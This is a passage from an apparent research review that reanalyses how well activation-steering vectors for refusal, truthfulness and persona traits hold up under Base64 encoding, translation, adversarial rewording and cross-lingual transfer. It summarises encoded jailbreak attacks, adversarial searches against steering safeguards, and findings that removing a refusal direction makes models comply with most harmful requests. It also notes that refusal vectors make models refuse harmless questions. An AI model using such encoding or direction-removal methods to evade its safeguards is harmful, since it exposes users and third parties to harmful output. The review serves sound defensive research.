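| Gemma, ITI | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.46 |

Building the vector from a tenth of the data changed refusal scores by at most 0.03, so a shortage of examples is probably not what limits these vectors.

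Role text sometimes raised the refusal score. In Llama 2 13B Chat, the score rose by 0.11 with difference-in-means steering and by 0.13 with each of the other three methods, including PCA, which had slightly lowered refusal on clean prompts. Four different vectors are unlikely to have all improved by nearly the same amount, so the role text probably made the model refuse more regardless of the steering.

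The standpoint rule lowered scores the most of the plain-text changes. Both refusal scores for Llama 2 7B Chat fell below the clean unsteered score of 0.65. On hallucination, Llama 2 13B Chat fell below 0.50 with every method, meaning it tended to pick the wrong option. Some of this is probably due to the models following the rule.

Relabelling the options made little difference to the Llama models. This is modest evidence in favour of difference-in-means steering, because the recipe records activations at the answer letter, and a vector that only raised the probability of "A" would not work once the labels are numbers. In Qwen, however, the average probability of refusing under difference-in-means steering fell only from 0.66 to 0.61, while accuracy, the share of questions on which refusal was the more likely answer, fell from 0.82 to 0.56. Many of Qwen's probabilities evidently lie close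 to 0.50, so a small shift changes many answers. Its retention is 0.92 by probability but 0.68 by accuracy, which would fail the third gate.

Without Base64, seven of the eight refusal settings pass the third gate, so the benchmark's finding of poor robustness depends mostly on that one stress. The one setting that still fails is ITI on Llama 2 7B Chat, where retention falls to 0.77 under the standpoint rule.

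### Translation into Chinese

Ding and colleagues ran the translation test only on refusal. Retention was above 0.80 in all eight settings, ranging from 0.85 for difference-in-means steering on Qwen to 1.03 for the same method on Gemma-7B, so English vectors seem to transfer well to Chinese.

The results look less favourable when we account for guessing by measuring how much of the margin above 0.50 remains. Difference-in-means steering on Llama 2 7B Chat keeps (0.72 − 0.50) / (0.77 − 0.50), or 81%, of that margin. Five other settings keep between 68% and 78%. The margin for difference-in-means steering grows slightly on Gemma-7B, from 0.08 to 0.10, and shrinks on Qwen, from 0.16 to 0.06.

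With difference-in-means steering, Qwen's accuracy fell from 0.82 in English to 0.58 in Chinese. Poor comprehension is probably not the cause, since Qwen comes from a Chinese company, Alibaba, and presumably handles Chinese well. The vector may have less effect on Chinese activations than on English ones, or the model may refuse less often in Chinese even without steering. ITI on the same model lost only 0.04 in probability, which counts somewhat against the second explanation, but only a run without steering could decide between them.

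### Scores under Base64

The hallucination scores below have the same layout as the refusal scores. A score of 0.50 means the same whichever answer is the target.

| Model and method | Unsteered | Steered | 10% of data | Role | Standpoint | 1/2 labels | Base64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B, difference in means | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.49 |
| Llama 7B, ITI | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.48 |
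| Llama 13B, difference in means | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Llama 13B, ITI | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Qwen, difference in means | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Qwen, ITI | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Gemma, difference in means | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Gemma, ITI | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.49 |

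When prompts are encoded in Base64, Llama 2 7B Chat's score falls from 0.78 to 0.49 with difference-in-means steering and from 0.83 to 0.48 with ITI. Gemma-7B's scores fall by about as much. Qwen's scores don't fall, but only because steering had barely raised them above chance. Across both behaviours, all 16 Base64 scores lie between 0.46 and 0.51.

Ding and colleagues take this as a sign that steering is sensitive to format even when the meaning stays the same. That assumes the models can decode the text. *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (2024) tested whether models could encode a message in Base64 and decode it again. Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 70B succeeded 0% of the time, and GPT-4 92%. The Llama result makes it unlikely that the Llama models in the benchmark understood much of the encoded text, but it doesn't prove they understood nothing, because doing both steps is harder than picking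 an answer to an encoded question. The test did not include Qwen or Gemma.

The accuracies support the same conclusion. In seven of the eight hallucination settings, accuracy under Base64 is exactly 0.50. A model guessing at random on 50 questions would get exactly 25 right only about 11% of the time, so seven such results out of eight would be very unlikely. A model that always gave the same letter would score exactly 0.50 every time, provided the target was A for half of the questions. One would expect this from a model that had been told to answer with a letter and couldn't read the question.

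For difference-in-means steering on hallucination in Llama 2 7B Chat, the variance of the gain drops from 0.04 on clean prompts to 0.00 under Base64. If the researchers computed the gain against the unsteered model on the same encoded questions, steering shifted every answer by almost the same amount. The target is sometimes A and sometimes B, so a sizeable uniform gain would require the model to distinguish the two answers. More likely, steering did almost nothing and the unsteered model was also at chance.

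Without unsteered scores, none of this rules out a real failure of steering, but for the Llama models that is the less likely explanation.

### A test that no method could pass

Suppose a model can't read Base64 and always scores 0.50 on it. Its clean score must be at most 0.50 / 0.80 = 0.625 to pass the third gate and at least 0.70 to pass the first. No steering method can meet both conditions, because the model can't read the prompt.

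Difference-in-means steering on Gemma-7B is the only refusal setting that passes the third gate. It passes only because its clean score was so low, and it ends up below chance under Base64. The standpoint rule lowered its score just as far.

Even this setting passes only when retention is measured by probability. Gemma-7B's accuracy with difference-in-means steering was 0.54 on clean prompts, 0.40 with the options relabelled and 0.38 under the standpoint rule. Measured by accuracy, the setting's worst retention is 0.70, and it fails.

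### Fifty questions and a duplicated row

The accuracies for hallucination and refusal on clean prompts are all multiples of 0.02, which suggests 50 questions per test. With 50 questions, an accuracy of 0.78 has a standard error of

√(0.78 × 0.22 / 50) ≈ 0.06

so the 95% interval is about ±0.12. For an average probability the error can be smaller but not larger than this formula gives at the same score. The Base64 falls of 0.26 to 0.35 in Llama 2 7B Chat are far too large to be noise. Most of the changes under role text and relabelling are 0.05 or less for refusal, and we can't read much into any one of them. Comparing the same questions before and after the change would give a tighter estimate, but that needs the individual answers.

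Gemma-7B's pass is also within the noise. Its clean score was 0.58, so it needed 0.464 under stress, and it got 0.48. That margin of 0.016 is a total of 0.8 over 50 questions, so the model would have failed if it had switched from confident refusal to confident compliance on one more question.

The headline hallucination result has a more serious problem. In the clean results for Llama 2 7B Chat, all five hallucination rows (unsteered and the four methods) are identical to the rows for the model's willingness to be corrected. Two unrelated sets of questions would not give the same accuracy, probability and variance in all five rows, so one group of rows must be a copy of the other.

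The PCA scores suggest that the hallucination block is the wrong one. With the same vector, PCA has a clean hallucination score of 0.36, but scores 0.68 with role text, 0.60 under the standpoint rule and 0.62 with relabelled options. It would be very odd for a vector to work far better on disturbed prompts than on clean ones. If that block is wrong, 0.78 and 0.83 are not hallucination scores, and we can't tell how far Llama 2 7B Chat fell. (The paper also reports two different scores for ITI with relabelled options on this model, 0.68 in the main text and 0.63 in the full results.) The duplication doesn't affect the Base64 scores or Gemma-7B's fall from 0.80 to 0.49.

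### A more consistent shift with no effect on behaviour

Ding and colleagues also looked inside the models to see what steering does under stress. For each prompt i they ran the model with and without the vector and recorded the difference between the two activations at the last token:

Δhᵢ = hᵢ (steered) − hᵢ (unsteered)

They computed two quantities from these differences. The first, which they call "Align", is the average length of Δhᵢ. They describe it as showing whether the shift follows the steering direction, but their formula measures only the shift's size. The second, directional consistency, is the average cosine similarity between each Δhᵢ and the mean of all of them. A value of 1 means that steering moved every prompt's activation in the same direction.

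| Refusal setting | | Clean | Base64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 13B, ITI | Size of shift | 54.7 | 62.4 |
| | Consistency | 0.60 | 0.91 |
| | Refusal score | 0.75 | 0.49 |
| Gemma-7B, difference in means | Size of shift | 16.9 | 30.8 |
| | Consistency | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| | Refusal score | 0.58 | 0.48 |

Under Base64, the internal shift became larger and more consistent in both models, while the refusal score dropped to chance. The researchers conclude from Llama 2 13B Chat that a coherent internal shift does not guarantee control over behaviour, yet they cite the same pattern in Gemma-7B as a reason why steering held up. The two models behaved alike and differ only in which side of the retention threshold they fell on, so the diagnostics can't explain why Gemma-7B passed and Llama 2 13B Chat failed.

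Consistency might rise because the model can't tell the encoded questions apart. The steering vector is the same for every prompt, so the shifts differ only because later layers process each prompt differently. If a model can't decode Base64, the encoded questions probably produce similar activations by the last token, where the surrounding instructions are also identical. Later layers would then respond to the vector in much the same way each time. If all the activations were identical, consistency would be exactly 1, even though the model couldn't distinguish what to refuse. If this explanation is right, the diagnostics agree with the other signs that the models weren't processing the questions' meaning.

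A third quantity is the overlap between the steering vector and the direction that helps the model on ability tests. Under Base64, this overlap fell from 0.020 to 0.007 in Llama 2 13B Chat and from 0.007 to 0.006 in Gemma-7B. Two random directions in Llama 2 13B's 5,120-dimensional activation space have an average overlap of about 0.011, so these figures are close to no overlap.

The researchers use the same measure, overlap, to explain why ITI damages Llama 2 7B Chat's general ability and difference-in-means steering doesn't. But the overlap is nearly the same for both, at 0.086 for ITI and 0.078 for difference-in-means steering. The size of the shift is a much more plausible explanation, because ITI moved the activations about 64 times as far (59.4 compared with 0.9).

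### Encoded attacks on newer models

*AlphaSteer* (2025) provides one of the missing comparisons by reporting how often models refuse encoded attacks with and without steering. It tests three newer models with 100 harmful questions, rewritten using several published attack methods. The Cipher attack hides requests in codes, and the Jailbroken attack uses encodings such as Base64. GPT-4o judged whether each reply was a refusal. The paper compares a plain refusal vector with a learned method that aims to push harmful prompts towards refusal and leave harmless ones alone. All figures are percentages.

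| Model | Measure | Unsteered | Refusal vector | Learned method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Cipher attacks refused | 0 | 100 | 63 |
| | Jailbroken attacks refused | 75 | 100 | 92 |
| | Harmless questions answered | 92.4 | 4.0 | 91.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Cipher attacks refused | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| | Jailbroken attacks refused | 71 | 100 | 95 |
| | Harmless questions answered | 97.2 | 71.6 | 95.6 |
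| Gemma 2 9B | Cipher attacks refused | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| | Jailbroken attacks refused | 68 | 96 | 99 |
| | Harmless questions answered | 82.0 | 6.0 | 79.2 |

Steering can change how a model responds to an encoded prompt. The plain refusal vector raised refusal of Cipher attacks from almost zero to 100% in all three models. But it also made Llama and Gemma refuse nearly every harmless question, so the high refusal rate is not evidence that the vector responds specifically to attacks. Qwen still answered most of the harmless questions, but its accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 96% to 1%.

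The learned method is more promising, because the steered model refused most encoded attacks and still answered harmless questions about as often as the unsteered model. But those harmless questions were in plain English. The method learned when not to steer from about 14,000 ordinary harmless prompts, none of which resembled encoded text, so it may push any unusual-looking text towards refusal. Some developers would accept a model that declines all encoded text, but that model would be refusing requests because of their format rather than their harm.

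The refusal rates without steering are hard to interpret too. The judge could only label a reply as rejecting the request or assisting with it, so a confused reply that did neither still got one of those labels. A refusal rate of 0% could therefore mean that the model understood the attack and complied, or that it misread the text and produced something useless.

*AlphaSteer* also reports refusal rates at different steering strengths. Against AdvPrompter, an attack in ordinary language, a strength of 0.1 raised refusal from 61% to 99%. Against three versions of FlipAttack, which scrambles the text, refusal stayed at 0% up to a strength of 0.3, then reached between 0% and 15% at 0.4 and between 84% and 100% at 0.5. A strength tuned on ordinary language would therefore have been far too low for FlipAttack. Another possible explanation for the Base64 failures in the fixed-setting benchmark,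 at least in any model that could partly read the text, is that the vector pointed in a useful direction but was too weak.

### Controls that would separate the explanations

The most urgent control is the unsteered model's score on the same encoded questions. Ding and colleagues may already have this score, since they would need unsteered answers to compute the variance of the gain under stress.

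The next step is to check whether the unsteered model can read the encoded questions. Researchers could ask it to decode each one, or to answer encoded questions with obvious answers, and then test steering only on the items it can read. They should also present the plain English questions with the instruction used in the Base64 version, to separate the effect of the instruction from the effect of the encoding. Reporting accuracy separately for targets labelled A and B would show whether a model was always giving the same letter.

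If a model passes the reading check but steering still fails, building a second vector from encoded examples would help locate the fault. If the new vector works, the model represents refusal differently in encoded text, and a developer could use one vector for each format or decode the text first. If it fails even at higher strengths, a single added direction may be unable to control refusal in that format. For refusal, the test also needs harmless requests in the same encoding, which neither study includes.

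Finding a capable enough model should be possible. *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (2026) tested Claude, GPT and Gemini models on 87 texts containing messages in Base64, and they recovered the messages from 86, 87 and 87 texts, respectively. Only their developers could steer these closed models, so outside researchers would need an open-weight model that passes the same check. They would also need more questions, because measuring an accuracy of about 0.75 to within 0.03 takes roughly 800.

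## Searches for small rewordings that defeat steering

The fixed-setting tests applied one change to every question. Le and Le instead used programs that searched for the small rewording of each question that weakened steering most. The programs usually succeeded, whatever the steering method, and Le and Le conclude that steering is structurally brittle. Their tables support the narrower conclusion that rewording removed much of the effect of vectors that worked on clean questions, although some rewordings may have changed what the question meant. Many other vectors did little even on clean questions, so their failure on reworded ones is weak evidence of brittleness.

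### The experiment

Le and Le used six sets of 1,000 yes-or-no questions from Anthropic, on conscientiousness, religion, self-improvement, alliance building, maximising impact and self-awareness. For each set they built vectors from 800 questions and tested them on 100. They compared four steering methods (difference-in-means, PCA, ODESteer and the whole-layer version of ITI) on Llama-3.2-3B and four Qwen models with 1.5, 4, 14 and 30 billion parameters. That makes 120 settings, each a combination of method, model and question set.

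Three programs then reworded the test questions, using synonyms, altered characters or words that fit the context. Each stopped once the steered model's probability of the target answer fell below 0.3. The published results are averages over the three programs.

### Measuring direction and strength

Written in log-odds, the steering gain on a question x is:

g(x) = LD(x, steered) − LD(x, unsteered), where LD = ln( P / (1 − P) )

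Le and Le compute two rates over the questions on which the steered model originally gave the target answer a probability above 0.3. With x′ as the reworded question, they are:

directional robustness = share of questions with g(x′) > 0

strength reduction = share of questions with g(x′) < g(x)

A robust vector scores high on the first and low on the second. The attack success rate is the share of all test questions on which the attack succeeds, and it depends only on the steered answer.

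Suppose steering raises the probability of the target answer from 0.70 to 0.80, and a search then finds a rewording that lowers it to 0.28. The table shows three hypothetical results for the unsteered model on the reworded question.

| Question | Steered | Unsteered | Gain | Direction kept | Strength kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0.70 | +0.54 | | |
| Reworded | 0.28 | 0.18 | +0.57 | Yes | Yes |
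| Reworded | 0.28 | 0.22 | +0.32 | Yes | No |
| Reworded | 0.28 | 0.35 | −0.33 | No | No |

All three count as successful attacks, even the first, where the vector did slightly more after the rewording than before.

The strength measure counts any loss as a failure, so a gain that slips from 0.54 to 0.53 counts as much as one that reverses. If rewording only added random noise to the gain, the gain would fall on about half of the questions, so the sensible baseline for strength reduction is 0.50 rather than zero.

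### Results

The attack success rate was 0.60 or higher in 117 of the 120 settings. The averages below cover 30 settings for each method and are calculated from the full results in the appendix.

| Method | Directional robustness, clean | Directional robustness, reworded | Strength reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| PCA | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.59 |
| ITI | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.64 |
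| ODESteer | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.70 |

No method was consistently the most robust. PCA lost strength least often, but it pushed in the right direction on fewer than half of the clean questions. ODESteer, which adapts its push to each input, did no better than the fixed vectors.

According to the abstract, directional robustness drops by up to 64%, meaning percentage points. The figure comes from PCA on Qwen3-14B, where the rate for self-improvement fell from 0.74 to 0.10. The appendix contains a slightly larger drop, from 0.93 to 0.28, for alliance building on the same model with difference-in-means steering.

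The abstract also claims that strength degrades on nearly every steerable input. That is roughly true of two models. Strength reduction averages 0.85 for Llama-3.2-3B and 0.80 for Qwen3-14B, but only 0.59 for the 1.5B model, 0.57 for the 30B model and 0.47 for Qwen3-4B. In the last of these, rewording strengthened the vector about as often as it weakened it. Across all 120 settings, only ten have a rate above 0.90. (For the 30B model, the main table prints figures under religion, conscientiousness and self-improvement that the appendix lists under the other three sets, so one of the two has the wrong labels.)

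### Vectors that did little to begin with

In 88 of the 120 settings, steering raised the average probability of the target answer on clean questions by less than 0.05 or not at all. Le and Le had already run ODESteer for five times its published duration because the published duration had little effect on these questions. The results for difference-in-means steering on conscientiousness show why the small effect on clean questions matters. The first three columns of figures are average probabilities of the target answer.

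| Model | Unsteered, clean | Steered, clean | Steered, reworded | Attack success | Directional robustness, clean → reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.82 | 0.53 → 0.50 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.26 | 0.86 | 0.97 → 0.52 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.13 | 0.88 | 0.44 → 0.52 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.21 | 0.90 | 0.90 → 0.41 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.14 | 0.90 | 0.53 → 0.59 |

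The attacks succeeded about equally often whether or not the vector had any effect. On the 30B model, steering slightly lowered the clean score, and the searches still succeeded on 90% of the questions. They were probably defeating the model's own answers, which they could have done just as well without steering. Running the same search against the unsteered model would test this, but Le and Le report unsteered scores only for clean questions. A high attack success rate is therefore evidence that small edits can change these models' answers, which researchers already knew long before steering was developed.

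The final probabilities are also a poor measure of damage, because the search stops at the first value below 0.3 and so tends to end a little below 0.3. This helps explain why the probabilities fall to about 0.25 or lower whatever the starting point, a result that Le and Le stress. The 30B model's values may be lower only because its confident answers flip in bigger jumps.

The 64-point drop is also weaker evidence than its size suggests. PCA steering raised Qwen3-14B's clean score on self-improvement only from 0.80 to 0.81. A vector that slightly strengthened whichever answer the model already preferred would produce the same pattern, because its gain would usually be positive while the model favoured the target answer and negative once a search had found a rewording that made the model prefer another. This is a guess, but it would explain why the rate fell so far below one half.

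### Scores of exactly one half

In 24 settings, directional robustness is 0.50 both before and after rewording. The measure depends on the direction of the gain, not on the answer, so this score does not support Le and Le's explanation that the steered model is at chance on the clean questions. Some of these models were far from chance. With PCA, the 30B model gave the conscientious answer an average probability of 0.94.

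It seems more likely that these vectors simply favour "Yes" or "No", the bias that Tan and colleagues found. On a balanced test, that bias helps exactly half of the questions, however they are worded. Le and Le don't break their results down by target answer, so this is an inference.

A steering vector can raise a score just by pushing the model towards one answer word. ODESteer raised Llama-3.2-3B's score on alliance building from 0.76 to 0.91, but the gain was positive on only half of the questions. A vector unrelated to alliances could produce this result by correcting a preference for "No". For example, an unsteered model with that preference might give the target answer a probability of 0.53 when it is "Yes" and 0.99 when it is "No", for an average of 0.76. A push of 1.75 in log-odds towards "Yes" would change these to 0.87 and 0.95, raising the average to 0.91.

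The best evidence for Le and Le's conclusion comes from the 12 settings in which the vector pushed at least 85% of clean questions in the right direction, because those vectors clearly did something related to the trait. After rewording, their average directional robustness fell from 0.90 to 0.48. The gain compares steered and unsteered answers to the same reworded question, so a general decline in the model can't fully account for the drop. The search somewhat exaggerates the drop because it looks for low-scoring steered answers, and so tends to pick wordings on which the vector happens to help less. Testing random rewordings of the same size would show how much of the drop an ordinary user would encounter.

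### Whether the questions kept their meaning

If a rewording reverses a question's meaning, a working steering vector should favour the opposite answer. Le and Le keep the original target answer, so they would count this as a failure. They report no human check of the reworded questions.

Earlier work on text classifiers gives reason to doubt that such rewordings preserve meaning. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) asked people whether edits by the same synonym program preserved the meaning of reviews. The average rating was 3.28 on a scale from 1 to 5, close to "not sure". When they tightened the similarity limits until people generally agreed that the meaning was preserved, and added a grammar check, the program's success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. Their stricter minimum similarity for swapped words was 0.9, while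 Le and Le used 0.5. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) found that programs that choose words by context preserve meaning even less well, because a word can fit a sentence and still change what it means.

On the other hand, *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), which introduced the synonym program, reports that people gave the edited text the same label as the original for 92% of film reviews and 85% of sentence pairs. For yes-or-no questions, keeping the label unchanged matters most. If 15% of Le and Le's rewordings reversed the question, the accuracy of a vector that was right 90% of the time would fall to 0.85 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.10 = 0.78. Reversals alone would have to affect more than half of the questions to lower it to 0.48, which seems unlikely. But an edit can also turn a question into nonsense or change its topic, leaving the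 vector little to act on. Meaning changes probably account for part of the fall, and only human ratings of these questions could establish how much.

### The choice of layer

Le and Le chose the steering layer with an automatic method from Sun, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *LayerNavigator*. It gives each layer a score

S = D + C, with D = B / (B + W)

where B is the spread between the positive and negative groups of activations along the steering vector and W is the spread within them. C measures how closely individual pairs agree with the overall direction. These are much the same properties that Braun and colleagues found to predict reliable steering.

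To test the choice, Le and Le reworded all the training questions, rebuilt the vectors and ran the method again. The layer shift is the distance between the two chosen layers:

layer shift = | layer chosen from clean text − layer chosen from reworded text |

According to the abstract, the chosen layer shifts by up to 17 positions, but the main table shows shifts of 20, and the appendix has one of 21 for ITI on the 1.5B model. Most shifts were much smaller. The layer moved by five positions or fewer in 73 settings and by ten or more in 27, 16 of which used PCA.

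A large shift in the chosen layer may be harmless. If layer 10 scores 1.50 and layer 25 scores 1.49, a tiny change in the text can move the choice by 15 layers, and steering may work equally well at either. Le and Le therefore also tried every layer to find the one that worked best, and measured how far the automatic choice was from it. Under rewording, the distance grew in 86 settings, shrank in 25 and stayed the same in 9. For ITI on Qwen3-14B and self-improvement, it grew from 1 layer to 21. This is better evidence of a problem, but if a vector has little effect on reworded text at any layer, the "best" layer is partly due to chance. Developers need to know how much steering effect they lose by using the automatic choice, which Le and Le show only in graphs.

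The method also chose layers far from the best one on clean text. With PCA on the 30B model, its choice for religion was 35 layers away. The vector that produced the 64-point drop was applied 16 layers from its best layer. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) finds that the layers where steering works depend strongly on the concept, and warns that testing at a fixed layer can make steering look unreliable when a strong intervention exists at another layer. Some of Le and Le's weak vectors might therefore have worked well at a different layer. Researchers have not agreed on how to choose the layer. *TopoSteer* (2026) proposes a competing measure based on how the activations connect, and proves that this measure can rise while D falls.

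### Vectors built from reworded text

If clean training questions produce fragile vectors, reworded ones might produce sturdier vectors. Le and Le tested this by applying both kinds of vector to clean and reworded test questions. They call building vectors from reworded questions adversarial training, though the model does not change.

The new vectors steered visibly better on reworded questions for PCA and difference-in-means, mostly in the mid-sized and larger models. ITI improved less, and ODESteer hardly at all. On clean questions, the new vectors generally worked about as well as the old ones, except for PCA at later layers of the larger models. The automatic method often missed the layer where the new vectors worked best, so a developer who relied on it would lose much of the benefit.

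This test is easier than the original one because the search programs generated the reworded questions to defeat the old vectors, and Le and Le did not run a new search against the replacement vectors. The replacements recover some of the lost effect on a fixed set of awkward wordings, but an attacker who could query the new system might find other wordings that defeat it just as easily.

### Searches against refusal and truthfulness

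None of the six question sets tests truthfulness or the refusal of harmful requests. Le and Le suggest that a safeguard for truthfulness could silently stop working when a user makes a typo, but they are extrapolating from questions about personality. Their failure rates probably don't transfer, because a chat model's training already gives it a strong tendency to refuse, and because a written refusal involves more than a choice between "Yes" and "No". Their results are still a good reason to run the same kind of search on steering for truthfulness and refusal.

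For refusal, *AlphaSteer* includes a search with the control that Le and Le lack. The search added machine-chosen text to harmful requests, with full access to the steering method, and ran for 200 steps against each of three versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The unsteered model resisted 57.5% of the attacks, the model with a plain refusal vector 79.5%, and the model with *AlphaSteer*'s learned method 95.5%. Steering therefore helped even when the attacker could search against it, though the test covers only one model and one kind of attack. The plain refusal vector also has the drawback of making this model refuse harmless requests.

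*Steering Beyond the Support* (2026) measured how much an attacker gains by searching against the steered model. On a 7B Mistral model with a defence trained on simulated jailbreaks, the attack success rate was 7.10% when the attacker ignored the steering, 12.55% when the search ran on the steered model, and 15.54% when the attacker also used knowledge of how the steering works. The rate roughly doubled but stayed low, at least for this kind of search.

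For truthfulness, the closest evidence is about detection rather than steering. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) looked for an honesty direction in five models, using TruthfulQA questions. On questions in their original wording, the direction separated honest from dishonest examples almost perfectly, with an AUC of at least 0.9997. (AUC is the chance that the direction ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.50.) On 106 held-out questions reworded with synonyms, a new sentence structure or translation into another language and back, the AUC was between 0.52 and 0.59. These were ordinary paraphrases, not ones selected to make detection fail. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tested three ways of detecting truthfulness in four model families and similarly concluded that they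 depend on superficial resemblance to the models' training text.

A steering vector built from the same kind of activations could easily have the same weakness. But it might not, since *AxBench* showed that how well a direction detects something poorly predicts how well it steers. A direct test would search for rewordings of TruthfulQA questions with steering on and off, and have people confirm that the rewordings had not changed the correct answer.

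## Transfer experiments between languages

Ding and colleagues tested English vectors on Chinese questions without comparing the results to an unsteered run in Chinese or to a vector built from Chinese prompts. Other studies include at least one of these comparisons and find that English refusal vectors work well in most languages where the model already refuses harmful requests, but only partly in languages where it rarely does. Nobody appears to have published a comparable experiment for truthfulness.

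### A shared direction and an equal effect

A full experiment tests the target language with no steering, with a vector from another language, and with a vector built in the target language. Each vector also needs to be tested in the language it was built in. *The Score Is Not the Structure* (2026) trained probes for grammatical agreement in 17 languages, and in four of them the probe did no better than guessing in its own language. A low transfer score from one of those four is not evidence about what the languages share.

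A model can use the same refusal direction in two languages and still respond differently to the same steering vector in each. Suppose it refuses once an activation reaches 10 along the English refusal direction. Harmful English prompts average 12 and harmless ones 2. In a second language, harmful prompts average 5 and harmless ones 2. Adding 5 along this direction would raise the second language's averages to 10 for harmful prompts and 7 for harmless ones. Since individual prompts scatter around these averages, the steered model would still answer some harmful requests and would refuse some harmless ones. A stronger vector would reduce the first error but increase the second, because it moves both groups equally. The best layer for steering can also differ between languages.

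### Refusal vectors in 14 languages

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated English prompts into 13 languages and built difference-in-means vectors from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts per language. They kept only harmful prompts that the model seemed inclined to refuse. They compared candidate vectors from different layers and token positions and chose the one whose removal lowered refusal most while barely changing the model's other first-word predictions. They then tested 572 harmful prompts in each language, translated the replies into English, and used the WildGuard classifier to label each one as refusal or compliance.

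The unsteered models complied at very different rates, shown here in per cent for five of the languages:

| Model | English | German | Thai | Korean | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.9 | 3.5 | 10.0 | 29.2 | 82.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.6 | 13.5 | 21.0 | 23.4 | 74.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.4 | 1.4 | 4.5 | 7.9 | 56.6 |

Yoruba, a West African language with few digital resources, stands out in all three models. The amount of available text can't fully explain these differences, since Llama complied with far more requests in Korean than in Thai.

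Removing the English refusal direction made the models comply with most harmful requests in every language. Directions from German, Chinese and Thai worked about as well, with compliance near or above 90% in all the languages where the models normally refuse. This is strong evidence that the languages share a refusal direction. Removal is a good way to test this because it has no steering strength to tune.

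A safeguard, however, would add the direction. Adding the English vector lowered Gemma's compliance to 0% in most languages, but only from 58% to 28% in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues used only harmful requests in this test, so it doesn't show whether the steered models also began refusing harmless ones.

### Languages in which the model rarely refuses

Vectors built from Yoruba transferred poorly to most other languages. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) repeated the procedure on Qwen2.5 14B with Belarusian, Bashkir (a Turkic language spoken in Russia) and Tajik to find out whether Yoruba was a special case. On a common 0-to-5 scale of language resources, Bashkir and Tajik are in class 1, Yoruba is in class 2, and Belarusian and Thai are in class 3.

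The table shows the percentage of harmful requests the model complied with after each direction was removed. A higher percentage means the model's refusals depended more on that direction.

| Direction removed | English | Belarusian | Bashkir | Tajik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9 | 24.7 | 87.9 | 92.0 |
| English | 99.8 | 99.8 | 97.7 | 99.1 |
| Belarusian | 93.2 | 95.5 | 89.5 | 96.5 |
| Bashkir | 5.9 | 43.9 | 72.2 | 84.6 |
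| Tajik | 33.2 | 71.9 | 88.6 | 92.0 |

In Bashkir and Tajik, the model complied with most requests before anyone intervened, so high figures in the last two columns can mislead. Ivanova corrects for this by calculating how much of the remaining refusal each removal eliminated:

Δ = (compliance after − compliance before) / (1 − compliance before)

The English direction scores 0.81 on Bashkir and 0.89 on Tajik, while the Tajik direction scores 0.00 on Tajik itself. The correction becomes unstable when little refusal remains. For example, removing the Bashkir direction lowered compliance in Bashkir by 16 points, which the formula converts to −1.30.

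Removing the Tajik direction raised compliance from 25% to 72% in Belarusian (Δ = 0.63) and from 5% to 33% in English. Ivanova's conclusion that directions from Bashkir and Tajik do not reliably affect refusal in any language tested is therefore too strong for Tajik. The Tajik direction evidently contains considerable information about refusal, and may appear ineffective in Tajik because the model refuses only 8% of requests in that language. With so few refusals, a procedure that learns from refused requests also has little data, which may explain why these vectors are weaker.

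The English direction removed more refusal than the own-language direction in all three languages. A vector built in the user's language therefore won't necessarily work better than an English one.

Adding the English vector cut compliance with harmful requests from 24% to 1% in Belarusian, from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. The drop in percentage points was about twice as large in Bashkir and Tajik as in Belarusian, but the model still complied far more often in those two languages. Ivanova did not add each language's own vector, so we can't compare how well it and the English vector strengthen refusal.

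### Overlap with the English direction

At layer 30, the layer used for steering, the Bashkir refusal direction was almost perpendicular to the English one, with a cosine similarity of about −0.01. The Bashkir direction was most similar to the English one at layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik direction at layers 20 to 25. Steering at those layers might work better, but Ivanova reports no such test.

Low overlap seems to be common in African languages. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, measured it for Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. For each language they took the difference r between average activations for harmful and harmless prompts, and calculated how much of the English difference it reproduced:

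retained component = (r_English · r_language) / (r_English · r_English)

This equals the cosine similarity multiplied by the ratio of the two lengths, so it combines direction and strength. For Swahili in Llama, the cosine similarity is 0.46 and the Swahili difference is 0.59 times as long as the English one, which gives 27%. The other 11 combinations of model and language in the main results retain between −7% and 9% for literal translations. Adapting the prompts to the local culture changed these figures little.

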